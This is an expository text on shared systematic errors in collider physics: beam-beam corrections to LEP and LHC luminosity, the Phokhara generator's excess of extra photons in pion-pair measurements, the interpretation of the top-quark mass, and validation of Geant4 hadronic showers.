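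The correction therefore relies on calculation. Voutsinas and colleagues simulated the colliding bunches with the program Guinea-Pig, and checked it by integrating the force on a single electron with separate code. The average deflections agreed within 0.4%. The researchers estimated the uncertainty of the whole correction at about 6%, mostly because they did not simulate each luminometer in detail. The calculation is good evidence for the correction, since the physics is ordinary electromagnetism, records of the bunch currents survive, and the experiments had measured the width and length of the bunches. The bunches were too thin for the experiments to measure their height reliably, but the bias hardly depends on it.

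Accelerator physicists at LEP knew that colliding beams deflect each other. Researchers designing the proposed International Linear Collider were the first to realise that this deflection biases Bhabha counts, and they published their study in 2007. Work on another future collider later led Voutsinas and colleagues to check LEP, and they know of no LEP experiment that had corrected for the effect. Their corrected number of neutrino types is 2.9918 ± 0.0081, about one standard deviation below 3. Most of the increase over the earlier value comes from correcting for the deflection, and about 0.0006 comes from an updated theoretical value for the neutrino width.

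### The error that the LEP experiments had allowed for

All four experiments also relied on the event generator BHLUMI to calculate the Bhabha rate, though they used different versions and ALEPH used another program in 1990. The collaborations listed an uncertainty of 0.061% for the most accurate version (OPAL reduced its own to 0.054% with an extra correction), and they treated this uncertainty as common to all four experiments when they combined their results.

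Janot and Jadach (2019), in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, recalculated the rate with two more decades of theory and data. Jadach had helped to write BHLUMI, and Janot was one of the four people who carried out the focusing study. They improved the treatment of collisions in which the electron and positron exchange a Z boson instead of a photon, and included events that create an extra pair of light particles. They also updated the vacuum polarisation, a quantum effect in which the exchanged photon briefly turns into a pair of charged particles.

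Every change lowered the predicted rate. Together, the changes mean that the LEP experiments had underestimated their luminosity by another 0.048%, within the 0.061% error they had allowed for. The table shows how the combined result changed with each step.

| Correction, added one after another | Number of neutrino types |
|---|---|
| Published result, before rounding | 2.9846 ± 0.0082 |
| Updated theoretical neutrino width | 2.9856 ± 0.0081 |
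| Z exchange | 2.9857 ± 0.0080 |
| Extra particle pairs | 2.9875 ± 0.0078 |
| Vacuum polarisation | 2.9893 ± 0.0074 |
| Focusing by the beams | 2.9963 ± 0.0074 |

The three changes to the calculated Bhabha rate shifted the measured number of light neutrino species by 0.0037, less than the 0.0046 uncertainty the experiments had assigned to that rate. Correcting for the focusing of the Bhabha electrons and positrons by the opposing beam shifted it by 0.0070. No experiment had included an uncertainty for this effect, and the correction left the combined uncertainty unchanged. The final value is half a standard deviation below 3.

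All of the corrections moved the result towards the expected answer, which is a reason to look at them closely, but none of them uses the neutrino count as an input. Karlen's *Number of Light Neutrino Types from Collider Experiments* (2020) gives the original and corrected values side by side in a review for the Particle Data Group, which compiles reference values for the field. It also gives a more direct count of 3.00 ± 0.08, from collisions in which only a single photon is detected. That count is ten times less precise, so it could not have revealed an error of 0.01.

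### Van der Meer scans at the LHC

Protons consist of quarks and gluons, so it is hard to find a proton process that is both easy to detect and precisely predicted. Balagura (2020), in *Van der Meer Scan Luminosity Measurement and Beam-Beam Correction*, explains that physicists at proton colliders therefore measure luminosity most accurately from the beams themselves. Simon van der Meer invented the usual method in 1968 for an earlier CERN collider.

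Suppose two bunches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ protons and meet $f$ times per second, which at the LHC is about 11,245. Let $\rho_1(x,y)$ and $\rho_2(x,y)$ describe how the protons of each bunch spread out across the beam, scaled so that each adds up to one. If operators shift one beam sideways by $(\Delta x, \Delta y)$, a luminometer records collisions at the rate

$$R(\Delta x,\Delta y) = \sigma_{\text{vis}}\, f\, n_1 n_2 \iint \rho_1(x+\Delta x,\,y+\Delta y)\,\rho_2(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

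Here $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$ is the cross section for collisions that this luminometer registers. Physicists want to determine this calibration constant, but they do not know the bunch shapes accurately.

Van der Meer's solution was to add up the rate over all possible shifts. For any point in the second bunch, the shifts carry the whole of the first bunch across it, so $\rho_1$ adds up to one wherever the point is. That leaves only $\rho_2$, which also adds up to one. Both shapes disappear, and

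$$\sigma_{\text{vis}} = \frac{1}{f\,n_1 n_2}\iint R(\Delta x,\Delta y)\,d\Delta x\,d\Delta y$$

Covering every combination of shifts takes a lot of beam time, so operators usually make one horizontal scan and one vertical scan. That is enough if the horizontal and vertical shapes of the bunches are independent of each other, which is nearly true at the LHC. The formula then becomes

$$\sigma_{\text{vis}} = \frac{2\pi\,\Sigma_x\Sigma_y\,R(0,0)}{f\,n_1n_2}, \qquad \Sigma_x = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\int R(\Delta x,0)\,d\Delta x}{R(0,0)}$$

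with $\Sigma_y$ defined in the same way. $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_y$ are the widths of the two scan curves, typically 110 to 160 micrometres. In ordinary running, the collaboration divides the luminometer's rate by $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$ to get the luminosity.

Operators run these scans about once a year, with a small number of widely spaced bunches. The collaborations then have to show that the calibration still holds in normal conditions, when the luminosity is far higher.

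### The force between the proton beams

*Impact of Beam-Beam Effects on Absolute Luminosity Calibrations* (Babaev, Barklow and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which the repulsion between proton bunches distorts the scan. When operators separate the beams, the repulsion pushes them a micrometre or two further apart. The true scan curve is therefore wider than it appears, and correcting for this raises $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$ by 1.4% to 2.8%. Each bunch also acts as a lens on the other, changing its size and shape by an amount that depends on the separation. Correcting for this lowers $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$.

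In the first years of the LHC, none of its four main experiments (ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb) corrected for either effect, because the calculation was too complicated, according to Balagura. Physicists proposed a method in 2012, and all four collaborations adopted it. It used a standard formula for the push between the beams and an approximation for the lens effect, which treated every proton as though it were at the centre of its own bunch. But the force stops growing in proportion to distance beyond about one standard deviation from the centre of the other bunch, so the strength of the lens effect varies considerably with a proton's position.

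The approximation gave a lens correction of only 0.2% to 0.4%, so physicists assumed that even a sizeable error in it would not matter much. Balagura's new simulation used the full force, and its results differed from the old ones by about 1%, depending on the properties of the beams. He concluded that this change had to be applied to all LHC cross sections measured after 2012.

The old lens correction was too small, so $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$ was too large, the luminosities were too low and the cross sections were too high. An error of 1% would raise a top-quark cross section of 830 pb by about 8 pb at both ATLAS and CMS, without changing how well the two results agree. The experiments had included the force between the beams in their uncertainty budgets, but they had underestimated how wrong their correction for it could be.

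Babaev and colleagues tested Balagura's result by comparing his program, B\*B, with an older one, COMBI. B\*B keeps one bunch fixed while calculating the effect on the other, whereas COMBI lets both bunches change. The two programs agreed closely, and both predicted a shift of about a percent in the luminosities LHC experiments had used in their publications. COMBI's result is the stronger evidence because it does not depend on Balagura's code.

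Babaev and colleagues estimate the full correction at about 0.2% to 1.2%, with an uncertainty of roughly half its size. The old method gave 1% to 1.5%. The new correction also depends on collisions elsewhere in the ring, because a bunch that collides at ATLAS is already disturbed when it reaches CMS. In one example, the correction is 0.52% if the bunches collide at only one experiment and 1.17% if they also collide at two others. The largest uncertainty usually comes from the rate at which protons oscillate around their path. This rate is a property of the whole ring, so a wrong value could affect several experiments at once.

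The CMS calibration shows the new correction in practice. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Precision luminosity measurement in proton-proton collisions*, reported these changes to $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$ for one of its luminometers:

| Correction | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Push between the beams | +1.72% | +1.61% |
| Lens effect | −1.09% | −1.00% |
| Distance that the beams moved | −0.88% | −0.75% |
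| Linked horizontal and vertical bunch shapes | +0.36% | +0.04% |
| All others | +0.26% | +0.23% |
| Total | +0.37% | +0.13% |

The lens correction is now about 1%, several times larger than the old approximation gave. The total correction is small only because large corrections of opposite sign nearly cancel, so an error in one of them would carry through to the total.

The stated uncertainties have fallen quickly. The ATLAS Collaboration (2022), in *Luminosity determination in pp collisions at √s = 13 TeV*, quoted 140.1 ± 1.2 inverse femtobarns for its data from 2015 to 2018, an uncertainty of 0.83%. Its uncertainties for earlier data had been 1.8% and 1.9%. CMS reached 0.73% for the same four years, down from 1.2% when it had analysed only 2015 and 2016. A 1% shift would have been within ATLAS's uncertainties for its early data, but it exceeds both collaborations' current uncertainties.

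### How far ATLAS and CMS luminosities are linked

ATLAS and CMS still do much of the calibration separately, with their own scans and luminometers. CMS also uses its tracker to check how far the beams moved, which gives the 0.88% correction in the table. ATLAS relies mainly on LUCID, a detector about 17 metres from its collision point. Transferring the calibration to normal running adds uncertainty, which also comes mostly from each experiment's own instruments.

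Both collaborations depend on the LHC's instruments for the number of protons in each bunch, $n_1$ and $n_2$. The CMS Collaboration describes one instrument that measures the total beam current to 0.2% and another that measures how the current is divided among the bunches. ATLAS also takes these numbers from the accelerator's instruments, as Lundberg (2024) explains in *Luminosity in ATLAS 2022 & 2023*. If the measured total is too high, both experiments get a $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$ that is too low. The instruments also count some stray protons that do not take part in the collisions. CMS corrects for them with another accelerator instrument and checks part of the correction against LHCb measurements. In 2018 the correction was about 0.3%.

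The scan method is another shared source of error, because both collaborations have to allow for bunches whose horizontal and vertical shapes are linked. CMS assigned an uncertainty of 0.25% to a possible bias in how it does this, and pointed out that ATLAS had not included such a source in its 0.83% uncertainty. If CMS is right, the ATLAS figure is a little too small.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation coefficient. CMS assigns about 0.3% to the force between the beams and 0.2% to the beam currents. If ATLAS had the same uncertainties from the same sources, and both were completely shared, ρ between the two luminosities would be

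$$\rho \approx \frac{0.3^2+0.2^2}{0.73\times0.83} \approx 0.2$$

The true value could be higher, because this leaves out everything else the scans have in common.

Physicists have to choose a value for the correlation ρ between the luminosity uncertainties whenever they combine results from the two experiments. For a combination of measurements of single top quarks produced together with a W boson, CMS lists luminosity uncertainties of 4.6% for ATLAS and 3.0% for CMS, with ρ = 0.31, which is equivalent to a common error of about 2.1% in both. The choice of ρ had little effect because the uncertainties from theoretical modelling were 10% and 19%, with ρ = 0.75. Modelling accounts for about 97% of the covariance between the two results, and luminosity for about 3%.

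Luminosity matters much more for processes that physicists measure precisely. Lundberg gives a top-quark pair cross section of 850 ± 3 ± 18 ± 20 pb at the higher energy the LHC has used since 2022. The last uncertainty, from luminosity, is the largest. Anyone combining such a result with one from CMS would need a well-founded value of ρ, because the two luminosity errors could make up much of the combined uncertainty.

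Publishing ratios is one way around the problem. Doglioni, Ekman and colleagues (2024) measured the rates of W and Z bosons in ATLAS data from 2022. The luminosity uncertainty of about 2.2% accounts for about 16 of the 20 pb uncertainty on their Z cross section of 744 pb. They also published the ratio of the top-quark-pair rate to the W rate, in which the luminosity cancels, along with any error it shares with CMS. But physicists cannot tell from a ratio whether both rates are too high.

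LHCb has a luminosity calibration whose weaknesses differ from those of the scan method. Its physicists inject a little gas into the beam pipe and use the protons' collisions with it to map the shape of each bunch directly. Because this method does not rely on a scan curve, the error in the lens correction would not affect it in the same way. It still requires the number of protons in each bunch, however, so an error in the beam-current instruments would remain.

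## Shared event generators

The LEP experiments used an event generator, BHLUMI, to turn their Bhabha counts into a luminosity. Most collider measurements depend on generators for more than luminosity, and collaborations on different continents often choose the same program, or programs built on the same approximations. If a program produces one kind of event too often, it shifts every result that relies on that rate.

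### The stages of a generator

A generator starts with the hard collision, the high-energy encounter that physicists want to study. It draws the outcome at random from probabilities that theorists calculate as a series. The leading order describes the bare process, the next order allows for one more emitted particle, and the order after that allows for two. Each order is much harder to calculate than the one before, so every generator leaves out the higher orders.

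The next stage is radiation, in which electrons emit photons, quarks emit gluons, and the gluons emit more gluons. Programs such as Pythia follow this shower until the energies fall to roughly 1 GeV. Below that, the strong force is too strong for the calculation to work, so the program switches to a model that groups quarks and gluons into the particles a detector can see. The model has adjustable settings, which physicists choose by comparing its output with earlier data.

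A wrong rate at any of these stages can affect the final result in several ways. If the generator sends too many particles into the region the detector covers, physicists overestimate the acceptance, the fraction of events they caught, and publish a cross section that is too low. Errors in the simulated background also matter. If the two simulated backgrounds that ATLAS subtracted from its top-quark counts had been 10% too high, the published cross section would have been about 1.2% too low.

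Shared event generators can also correlate errors through jet calibration. ATLAS and CMS each compare jets in different parts of their detector using events with two jets, whose momenta should balance. Extra radiation upsets the balance, and both collaborations use similar generators to predict by how much, according to *Combination of measurements of the top quark mass*.

### Measuring pion pairs with a radiated photon

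The muon acts as a small magnet, and quantum effects make it slightly stronger than the simplest theory predicts. Hadronic vacuum polarisation, in which a photon briefly turns into particles made of quarks, is the hardest of these effects to calculate. Theorists can work out its size from measurements of how often electrons and positrons annihilate into such particles. Annihilation into two pions, the lightest of these particles, accounts for 73% of the effect.

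Physicists need the two-pion cross section at many energies, mostly below 1 GeV. The CMD-3 experiment in Russia changed the energy of its beams step by step. KLOE in Italy, BESIII in China and BaBar in California worked at colliders that ran at nearly fixed, higher energies, so they used a method called radiative return. Sometimes the electron or positron emits a photon before the collision, which lowers the energy of the collision itself. If the beams have a total energy of $\sqrt{s}$ and the photon carries away $E_\gamma$, the pions are produced at an energy $\sqrt{s'}$ given by

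$$s' = s\left(1-\frac{2E_\gamma}{\sqrt{s}}\right)$$

Pion production peaks near 0.775 GeV because of a short-lived particle called the ρ. To lower the collision energy to that value, the photon has to carry away about 5.3 GeV at BaBar, 1.8 GeV at BESIII and only 0.22 GeV at KLOE.

Physicists calculate a cross section by counting pion pairs at each energy and dividing by the luminosity, the fraction of events that their detector and selection keep, and the probability that the beams emit a suitable photon. KLOE, BESIII and the American experiment CLEO-c all took the last two numbers from the generator Phokhara, which includes the main photon and at most one extra photon.

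### BaBar measures the extra photons

BaBar tested the program against its own data in *Measurement of additional radiation in the initial-state-radiation processes* (Lees, Poireau et al., 2023). The researchers selected events with one energetic photon and two charged particles, either muons or pions. Most extra photons fly out close to the beams, where the detector cannot record them, so the researchers used conservation of energy and momentum to work out from the detected particles whether a photon was missing and how much energy it had.

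Phokhara produced too many extra photons, but only at small angles to the beams, where the ratio of data to simulation was 0.763 ± 0.019 for muon pairs and 0.750 ± 0.008 for pion pairs. At larger angles the ratios were 0.96 ± 0.03 and 0.98 ± 0.03. About 3.5% of muon events and 3.4% of pion events had two extra photons, which Phokhara cannot produce. An older generator, AfkQed, agreed with the overall rate of extra photons to within about 6%, although it sends all the extra photons from the beams exactly along the beam direction.

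A 25% error in the number of extra photons need not cause an equal error in a cross section. Davier, Hoecker and colleagues (2023), in *Tensions in e+e-→π+π-(γ) measurements*, explained why for muon pairs under BaBar's conditions. Events with an extra photon above 50 MeV add about 37% to the leading-order cross section, while very soft photons and photons that are emitted and reabsorbed subtract about 39%. The total therefore changes by only about −2%, and theorists know it well. But an experiment that keeps one contribution and rejects part of the other loses this cancellation and has to rely on the generator for the part it rejected.

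BaBar's selection keeps nearly all events with extra photons, and the experiment measures the ratio of pion pairs to muon pairs, in which much of the effect of radiation cancels. Lees and colleagues estimated that faults in Phokhara change the BaBar acceptance by about 0.03%, compared with a total systematic uncertainty of 0.5%.

KLOE and BESIII mostly select events that look as if they contain a single photon. In its 2008 analysis, KLOE inferred the photon from the two charged particles instead of detecting it. If an extra photon left along the opposite beam, this calculation overestimated the particles' mass, and the selection kept only about a quarter of such events. BESIII detected the main photon, but its selection rejected about 92% of events with an extra photon above 50 MeV.

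Davier and colleagues considered two explanations for why Phokhara produces too many events with one extra photon. Two-photon radiation should barely change the total rate, so the events with two extra photons must be balanced by fewer events with one or none. If the reduction falls on events with none, it cannot explain the excess, and the program must contain a mistake. If it falls on events with one, Phokhara has too many of them because it stops one order too early. The sizes roughly fit this second explanation. In the muon data, about 14.7% of events had one extra small-angle photon, and the measured ratio implies about 19% in Phokhara. The difference of 4.6 percentage points is not far from the 3.5% of events with two extra photons. Davier and colleagues found this explanation more natural, but thought the truth probably lay in between.

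| Measurement | Bias if Phokhara has a mistake of its own | Bias if it only stops too early | Uncertainty assigned to radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLOE, 2008 analysis | 2.0% too low | 0.7% too low | 0.5% |
| BESIII | 3.2% too low | about zero | 0.5% |

The 2.0% for KLOE is 3.5% × ¾ × ¾. Two extra photons can divide between the two beam directions in four ways, three of which put at least one photon opposite the main one, and the selection loses three quarters of those events. The figures in that column leave out Phokhara's excess of single extra photons, which has the opposite effect. With an excess as large as the one BaBar saw, the KLOE bias at the peak would shrink to about 1%.

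These estimates favor BaBar because they would raise KLOE's cross sections, which lie below BaBar's. Four of the five people who made the estimates belong to BaBar. They used a simplified detector and cautioned that the numbers "cannot be taken at face value" until KLOE and BESIII redo their own analyses. They also tried another generator, KKMC, in the KLOE configuration, and found that it would lower the KLOE result.

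### What KLOE, BESIII and Belle II found

KLOE and BESIII have replied in Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, a review by most of the researchers who work on the prediction. KLOE found that a newer version of Phokhara agreed very well with McMule for muons and pions, and with KKMC to within about 0.5% for muons over most of the energy range. For pions with the main photon at a large angle, Phokhara and AfkQed differed by less than 1% at the peak.

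KLOE concluded that Phokhara has no mistake at the order it claims to include. The agreement with McMule is good evidence for that, but not about the effect of a second extra photon, because McMule's calculation of this process stops at the same order. The comparison with AfkQed, which does approximate higher orders, suggests that the generator is unlikely to explain why KLOE's 2010 result is so low. These studies are preliminary and leave out the detector's response. KLOE is now analysing about seven times as much data, with the result hidden, and aims for a precision of 0.4%.

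BESIII replied that the estimate of 3.2% ignored a correction that removes part of the error. The correction comes from measuring how often the detector finds the main photon, using a looser selection that extra photons disturb much less. BESIII puts the remaining effect at 1% or less, and three generators gave the same selection efficiency for muon pairs to about that level. This answers the larger estimate, but an error of 1% would still be about as large as the 0.9% systematic uncertainty BESIII quoted for the whole measurement. BESIII is developing a selection that does not require detecting the main photon and is largely insensitive to the problem.

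Belle II, a newer experiment in Japan, studied events with three pions and saw the same excess of extra photons in Phokhara. *New BaBar studies of high-order radiation* (Malaescu, 2024) called this an independent confirmation. The Belle II result is stronger evidence than another comparison of programs because it comes from a separate detector and data set. Belle II assigned a 1.2% uncertainty to the generator, more than twice what KLOE and BESIII had allowed for radiation.

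### The new BaBar result and the muon

In November 2026 BaBar published a second measurement, *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e-→π+π-(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026). The first, from 2009, identified each particle as a pion or a muon from its signals in the detector. The new one separates them statistically by fitting the mixture of angles at each energy, since pions tend to come out sideways relative to the main photon, while muons come out more evenly or along its direction. It used all of BaBar's data, about twice as much as before, and simulated the signal with Phokhara instead of AfkQed, which the 2009 analysis used.

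The table shows the two-pion contribution to the muon's magnetic moment for energies between 0.3 and 1.4 GeV, in units of 10<sup>−10</sup>. The first uncertainty is statistical and the second systematic.

| BaBar measurement | Two-pion contribution |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 513.3 ± 2.2 ± 3.1 |
| 2026 | 525.9 ± 3.5 ± 3.8 |
| Both combined | 517.8 ± 2.4 ± 3.3 |

Over the energy range that CMD-3 covered, the new analysis gives 520.7 and CMD-3 gives 520.3, each with an uncertainty of four to five. This agreement is more informative than agreement between two radiative-return experiments, because CMD-3 did not need a radiated photon to reach low energies. In the narrower range that all the recent experiments share, the new result is 1.4 standard deviations above BaBar's old one and 0.9 below CMD-3's.

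The BaBar team hid its result using six secret factors held by three people, but a bookkeeping error in the pion-finding efficiency still got into preliminary results in 2025, after the team had removed the factors. The team then found the error, hid the result again and repeated the work. The corrected cross section is about 2% higher near the peak, and about 1.6 percentage points of that come from the efficiency correction.

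The predicted magnetic moment of the muon depends on the two-pion cross section. In 2021 the measured moment exceeded theorists' 2020 prediction by (251 ± 59) × 10<sup>−11</sup>, or 4.2 standard deviations, which many physicists took as a possible sign of unknown particles. That prediction used electron-positron data, mostly from BaBar and KLOE. The CMD-3 result then disagreed with KLOE by about five standard deviations. Aliberti and colleagues concluded that they could no longer combine the data meaningfully, and based their prediction on lattice QCD, a method that calculates the strong force numerically on a grid of points in space and time. The measurement now exceeds the prediction by (38 ± 63) × 10<sup>−11</sup>, which is within the uncertainty.

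In Malaescu's 2024 calculation, a prediction from BaBar, CMD-3 and the decays of tau particles differed from the measured moment by 2.5 standard deviations, and adding KLOE increased the difference to more than five. The new BaBar result does not change the official prediction, which no longer uses these data. But it supports a larger two-pion contribution, which brings the data closer to the lattice calculation and makes unknown particles a less likely explanation of the old gap. It is still unclear whether Phokhara made KLOE's result too low, and KLOE's new analysis will be the most direct test.

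### What the simulated top quark mass means

The top quark mass is a harder case than Phokhara because physicists disagree about what the measured quantity means, whereas with Phokhara they agree on what the right answer would be.

ATLAS and CMS reconstruct top quarks from their decay products. They simulate samples with different top masses and find the mass that best matches the data, so the result is the value of a setting in the event generator. The two collaborations combined fifteen measurements to obtain 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV. Both used Pythia 6 to simulate radiation and the formation of visible particles, although ATLAS paired it with Powheg and CMS with MadGraph.

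Theorists need a top mass that their equations define. The pole mass is roughly the mass the quark would have as a free particle, but quarks are never free, so this definition has a small built-in ambiguity. The MSR mass avoids the ambiguity by using a chosen energy scale to set how much of the quark's own field counts towards its mass. The mass setting in the generator matches neither definition exactly, because it depends on how the program handles low-energy radiation.

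Some theorists argue that the simulated mass is essentially the pole mass, with an uncertainty of a few hundred MeV. Others think that the two differ by 200 to 1,000 MeV, according to *Interpreting the top quark mass using simulations of top-flavoured mesons* (2026). Calibrations of the generators against theoretical calculations support a real difference. *Top-quark mass interpretation from simulation of top-flavoured mesons* (2026) cites a calibration that gives 350 to 600 MeV, depending on the generator. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) gives 600 to 900 MeV, depending on the order of the calculation. The calibrations agree much better on the MSR mass at a scale of 1 GeV, which is close to the energy at which generators stop their showers. The simulated mass matches it to about 200 MeV.

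More experiments do not help determine the pole mass, because the difference between it and the simulated mass is a shared error. Averaging does not remove this difference, and it cancels when physicists compare results. The fifteen measurements can therefore agree with each other whether the difference is zero or 900 MeV. If the collaborations halved their uncertainty with more data, they would know the generator's mass setting twice as precisely but the pole mass hardly better.

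The combined uncertainty of 0.33 GeV is valid for the simulated mass, but none of the combination's 25 categories of systematic uncertainty covers the conversion to another mass definition. ATLAS and CMS leave that conversion to theorists. The error arises when someone puts 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV into an equation that needs the pole mass. If the difference Δ between the two masses is 600 MeV, the input is wrong by nearly twice its stated uncertainty.

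Physicists can also extract the pole mass by comparing a measured cross section with a theoretical calculation, as ATLAS did in *Measurement of the top-quark pole mass in dileptonic tt̄+1-jet events* (2025). This method depends much less on the mass setting in the simulation, but it still uses generators to correct for the detector and for particles outside its range. ATLAS assigned an uncertainty of 0.39 GeV just to the simulation of the leftover pieces of the protons. The theoretical calculation can also be incomplete. CMS estimated that including some neglected effects, such as the attraction between slow-moving top quarks, would raise its extracted pole mass by about 1 GeV.

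### Comparing two generators

Collaborations commonly repeat an analysis with a second generator and take the change in the result as the uncertainty. For the top mass, ATLAS compared Powheg with MC@NLO, and CMS compared MadGraph with Powheg. ATLAS also replaced Pythia with Herwig, which models the formation of visible particles differently. The choice of generator for the hard collision contributes only 0.08 GeV to the combined uncertainty.

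Comparing two event generators often finds programming mistakes and shows how much a result depends on the parts that differ. But errors in the parts they share cancel in the difference, just as a shared error cancels between two experiments. For example, in the calibration that put the gap between the simulated mass and the pole mass at 350 to 600 MeV, comparing the generators at the two ends of that range could reveal at most the 250 MeV by which they differ and would miss the 350 MeV they have in common.

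In *QED corrections to e+e-→π+π-(γ) with amplitude-level resummation*, Delorme, Earnshaw and colleagues (2026) built the same calculation of pion production separately into the generators KKMC and Sherpa, and the cross sections agreed to about 0.04%. They estimated that the terms both calculations omit have an effect of about 0.4% for collisions at 4 GeV and 0.9% at 10 GeV. Using the difference between the programs as the error estimate would therefore have understated the uncertainty by a factor of ten or twenty. At the low energies where CMD works, the estimated effect was 0.005%, so the same practice would have overstated the uncertainty.

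Both programs also use the same simplified picture of the pion. A pion is made of quarks and has a size, but the standard calculation treats it as a point when it radiates, then corrects for its structure with a single measured factor. This approach did not reproduce the difference CMD-3 measured between how often positive and negative pions fly forwards, but two methods that include the pion's structure inside the calculation did.

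For CMD-3, the main effect is on this asymmetry, which largely cancels in the total rate. In radiative return, similar corrections can change the total rate itself. *Radiative corrections and Monte Carlo tools for low-energy hadronic cross sections* (2024) compares seven generators in five situations modelled on real experiments, but could not determine the size of the change. Aliberti and colleagues judge that none of the seven treated this process satisfactorily, and that those that tried used the simplified picture. They warn against taking the spread among the generators as the theoretical error.

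The spread between generators can also overstate the uncertainty. For a setup like BaBar's, KKMC and AfkQed differed by a few percent at low energies, and researchers could trace such differences to known features of the programs. Such a difference reflects the limitations of the weaker program more than the uncertainty of the better one.

All seven generators took the pion's structure from the same fit to measurements, so their agreement could not reveal an error in the fit. In a related case, BaBar's simulation used a description of the pion based on the collaboration's 2009 result. When the team substituted one resembling CMD-3's data, it found that its 2025 method would have changed the muon spectrum by more than 2%. The team changed the method, and the effect became negligible. Running a second generator with the same description of the pion, an input that generators usually share, would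 not have exposed the problem.

Theorists can also test an approximation by running one program with and without it. This measures the effect of the approximation, which a comparison between two programs that both use it would miss. *Next-to-leading order corrections to radiative pion pair production via dispersion relations* (Carloni Calame, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible for radiative return by adding the pion's structure to the calculation in the generator BabaYaga@NLO. Where the data allow it, measuring the radiation directly is better. BaBar counted extra photons and found a 25% excess in a program that several collaborations had trusted for years, without relying on another generator to be correct.

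## Shared detector simulation

Rival collaborations also simulate their detectors with the same toolkit, Geant4. *A Roadmap for HEP Software and Computing R&D for the 2020s* (2017) places it at the core of simulation in almost every high-energy physics experiment. *Validating Geant4 against calorimeters beam tests* (Hugo, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2024) reports that all the main LHC experiments use it for the data they are taking now. An error in Geant4 could therefore enter the results of ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb at the same time.

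### How Geant4 follows a particle

Each collaboration describes its own detector to the program, including the shapes, materials and magnetic field. Geant4 then moves every particle through this model in small steps. For each kind of interaction the particle could undergo, it draws a random distance to the next one:

$$d = -\frac{\ln u}{n\,\sigma}$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $n$ is the number of nuclei per unit volume and $\sigma$ is the cross section for that interaction with a nucleus. A larger cross section gives shorter distances. Geant4 compares these distances with the distance to the edge of the current piece of material and moves the particle by the shortest, bending its path in the magnetic field and subtracting the energy it loses by ionising atoms. If the particle interacts, a model generates the outgoing particles, which Geant4 then follows. The collaboration's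 own software turns the deposited energy into simulated electronic signals.

Theory describes electrons and photons well, but hadrons, such as pions and protons, are much harder to describe. A pion that hits an iron nucleus can release more pions, protons and neutrons, which hit further nuclei and build up a hadronic shower. Theorists cannot calculate most of these collisions from first principles, so Geant4 contains many approximate models, each valid for certain particles and energies. Experimenters choose a combination of these models, called a physics list, as *Impact of Detector Simulation in Particle Physics Collider Experiments* (2017) explains.

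One widely used list, FTFP_BERT, combines two main models. At low energies, the Bertini model follows a particle as it strikes the protons and neutrons in a nucleus one after another. At high energies, the Fritiof model treats the collision as stretching strings between quarks, and the strings then break into new particles. Where the two models' energy ranges overlap, Geant4 picks one at random and is more likely to pick Fritiof at higher energies.

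ATLAS uses only physics lists that the Geant4 developers supply, so that it works with tested combinations of models (*The ATLAS Simulation Infrastructure*, 2010). By 2009 ATLAS and CMS had both chosen QGSP_BERT as their default (Apostolakis and Ribon, *Geant4 Simulation for LHC experiments*, 2009). By 2011 CMS had moved to a variant that includes the Fritiof model, while ATLAS kept the old list. Recent tests for both collaborations use FTFP_BERT or a version that ATLAS proposed, which switches between the Fritiof and Bertini models at different energies. The collaborations can therefore choose different lists and still share most of the physics inside them.

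### From a wrong pion to a wrong jet

A calorimeter, the part of a detector that measures energy, usually gives a smaller signal for a pion than for an electron of the same energy. To correct for this when they measure jets, physicists divide the real signal by the simulated response. If errors in how Geant4 simulates pions make the simulated response to jets too large by a fraction δ, a jet of energy $E$ is measured as $E/(1+\delta)$. With δ = 3%, a 100 GeV jet is measured as about 97 GeV.

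In-situ calibration then removes most of the error. Physicists select events in which a single jet recoils against a Z boson that decays to two electrons or two muons, whose momenta they can measure accurately. In the simulation the jet's momentum balances the Z boson's, but in the data it is about 3% too low. They scale up the jets in the data to correct the difference, which works even if nobody knows that pions caused the difference.

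The correction is exact only for jets like those in the calibration sample. As an illustration, suppose the simulated signal for hadrons is 4% too large, and hadrons that shower in this way carry 65% of the energy in the calibration jets but 75% in the jets of interest. The error in δ is then 2.6% for the calibration jets and 3.0% for the jets of interest, so calibration leaves an error of 0.4 percentage points. A small part of a Geant4 error can therefore survive in both collaborations' results. Jets from b quarks are an important case, and ATLAS and CMS treat their energy uncertainty as strongly correlated between the experiments.

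Balancing jets against Z bosons mainly corrects the average jet energy. Jets of the same energy still give different signals, and a simulation with too little variation makes the detector look more precise than it is. Physicists can compensate by adding random variation to the simulated jets. If the real spread is 10% and the simulated spread is 8%, they add 6%, because 8² + 6² = 10². This reproduces the overall spread but does not correct whatever made the simulated showers too uniform, such as the wrong mix of particles.

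### Comparisons with real detector modules

The most direct test of Geant4's showers is to fire particles of known type and energy into a spare piece of a detector and compare the signals with a simulation of the same arrangement. In *Validation of Geant4 hadronic physics with LHC data*, Apostolakis, Dotti and Ribon (2011) compared Geant4 with test-beam data from ATLAS and CMS calorimeter modules. The simulated average signal was right to within a few percent, but the simulated spread was about 10% too narrow for both detectors, with every physics list of interest to the LHC experiments. Since the error had the same direction and roughly the same size in two very different calorimeters, using different hardware would have given the collaborations little protection against it.

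*Study of energy response and resolution of the ATLAS Tile Calorimeter* (2021) reports a later test, done in 2017 with pions, kaons and protons of 16 to 30 GeV. Data and simulation agreed within uncertainties of a few percent. *Testing ATLAS calorimeters with Geant4 and FLUKA.CERN* (D'Andrea, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a series of Geant4 versions. Version 10.4, from 2017, matched the spread of the pion signals, but more recent versions did not.

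| Detector tested | Geant4 version | Simulation compared with data |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS and CMS modules | 9.4 | Average signal within a few percent, spread about 10% too narrow |
| ATLAS tile calorimeter, pions | 10.4 | Spread in good agreement |
| ATLAS tile calorimeter, pions | 10.6 and later | Spread 15–20% too narrow |
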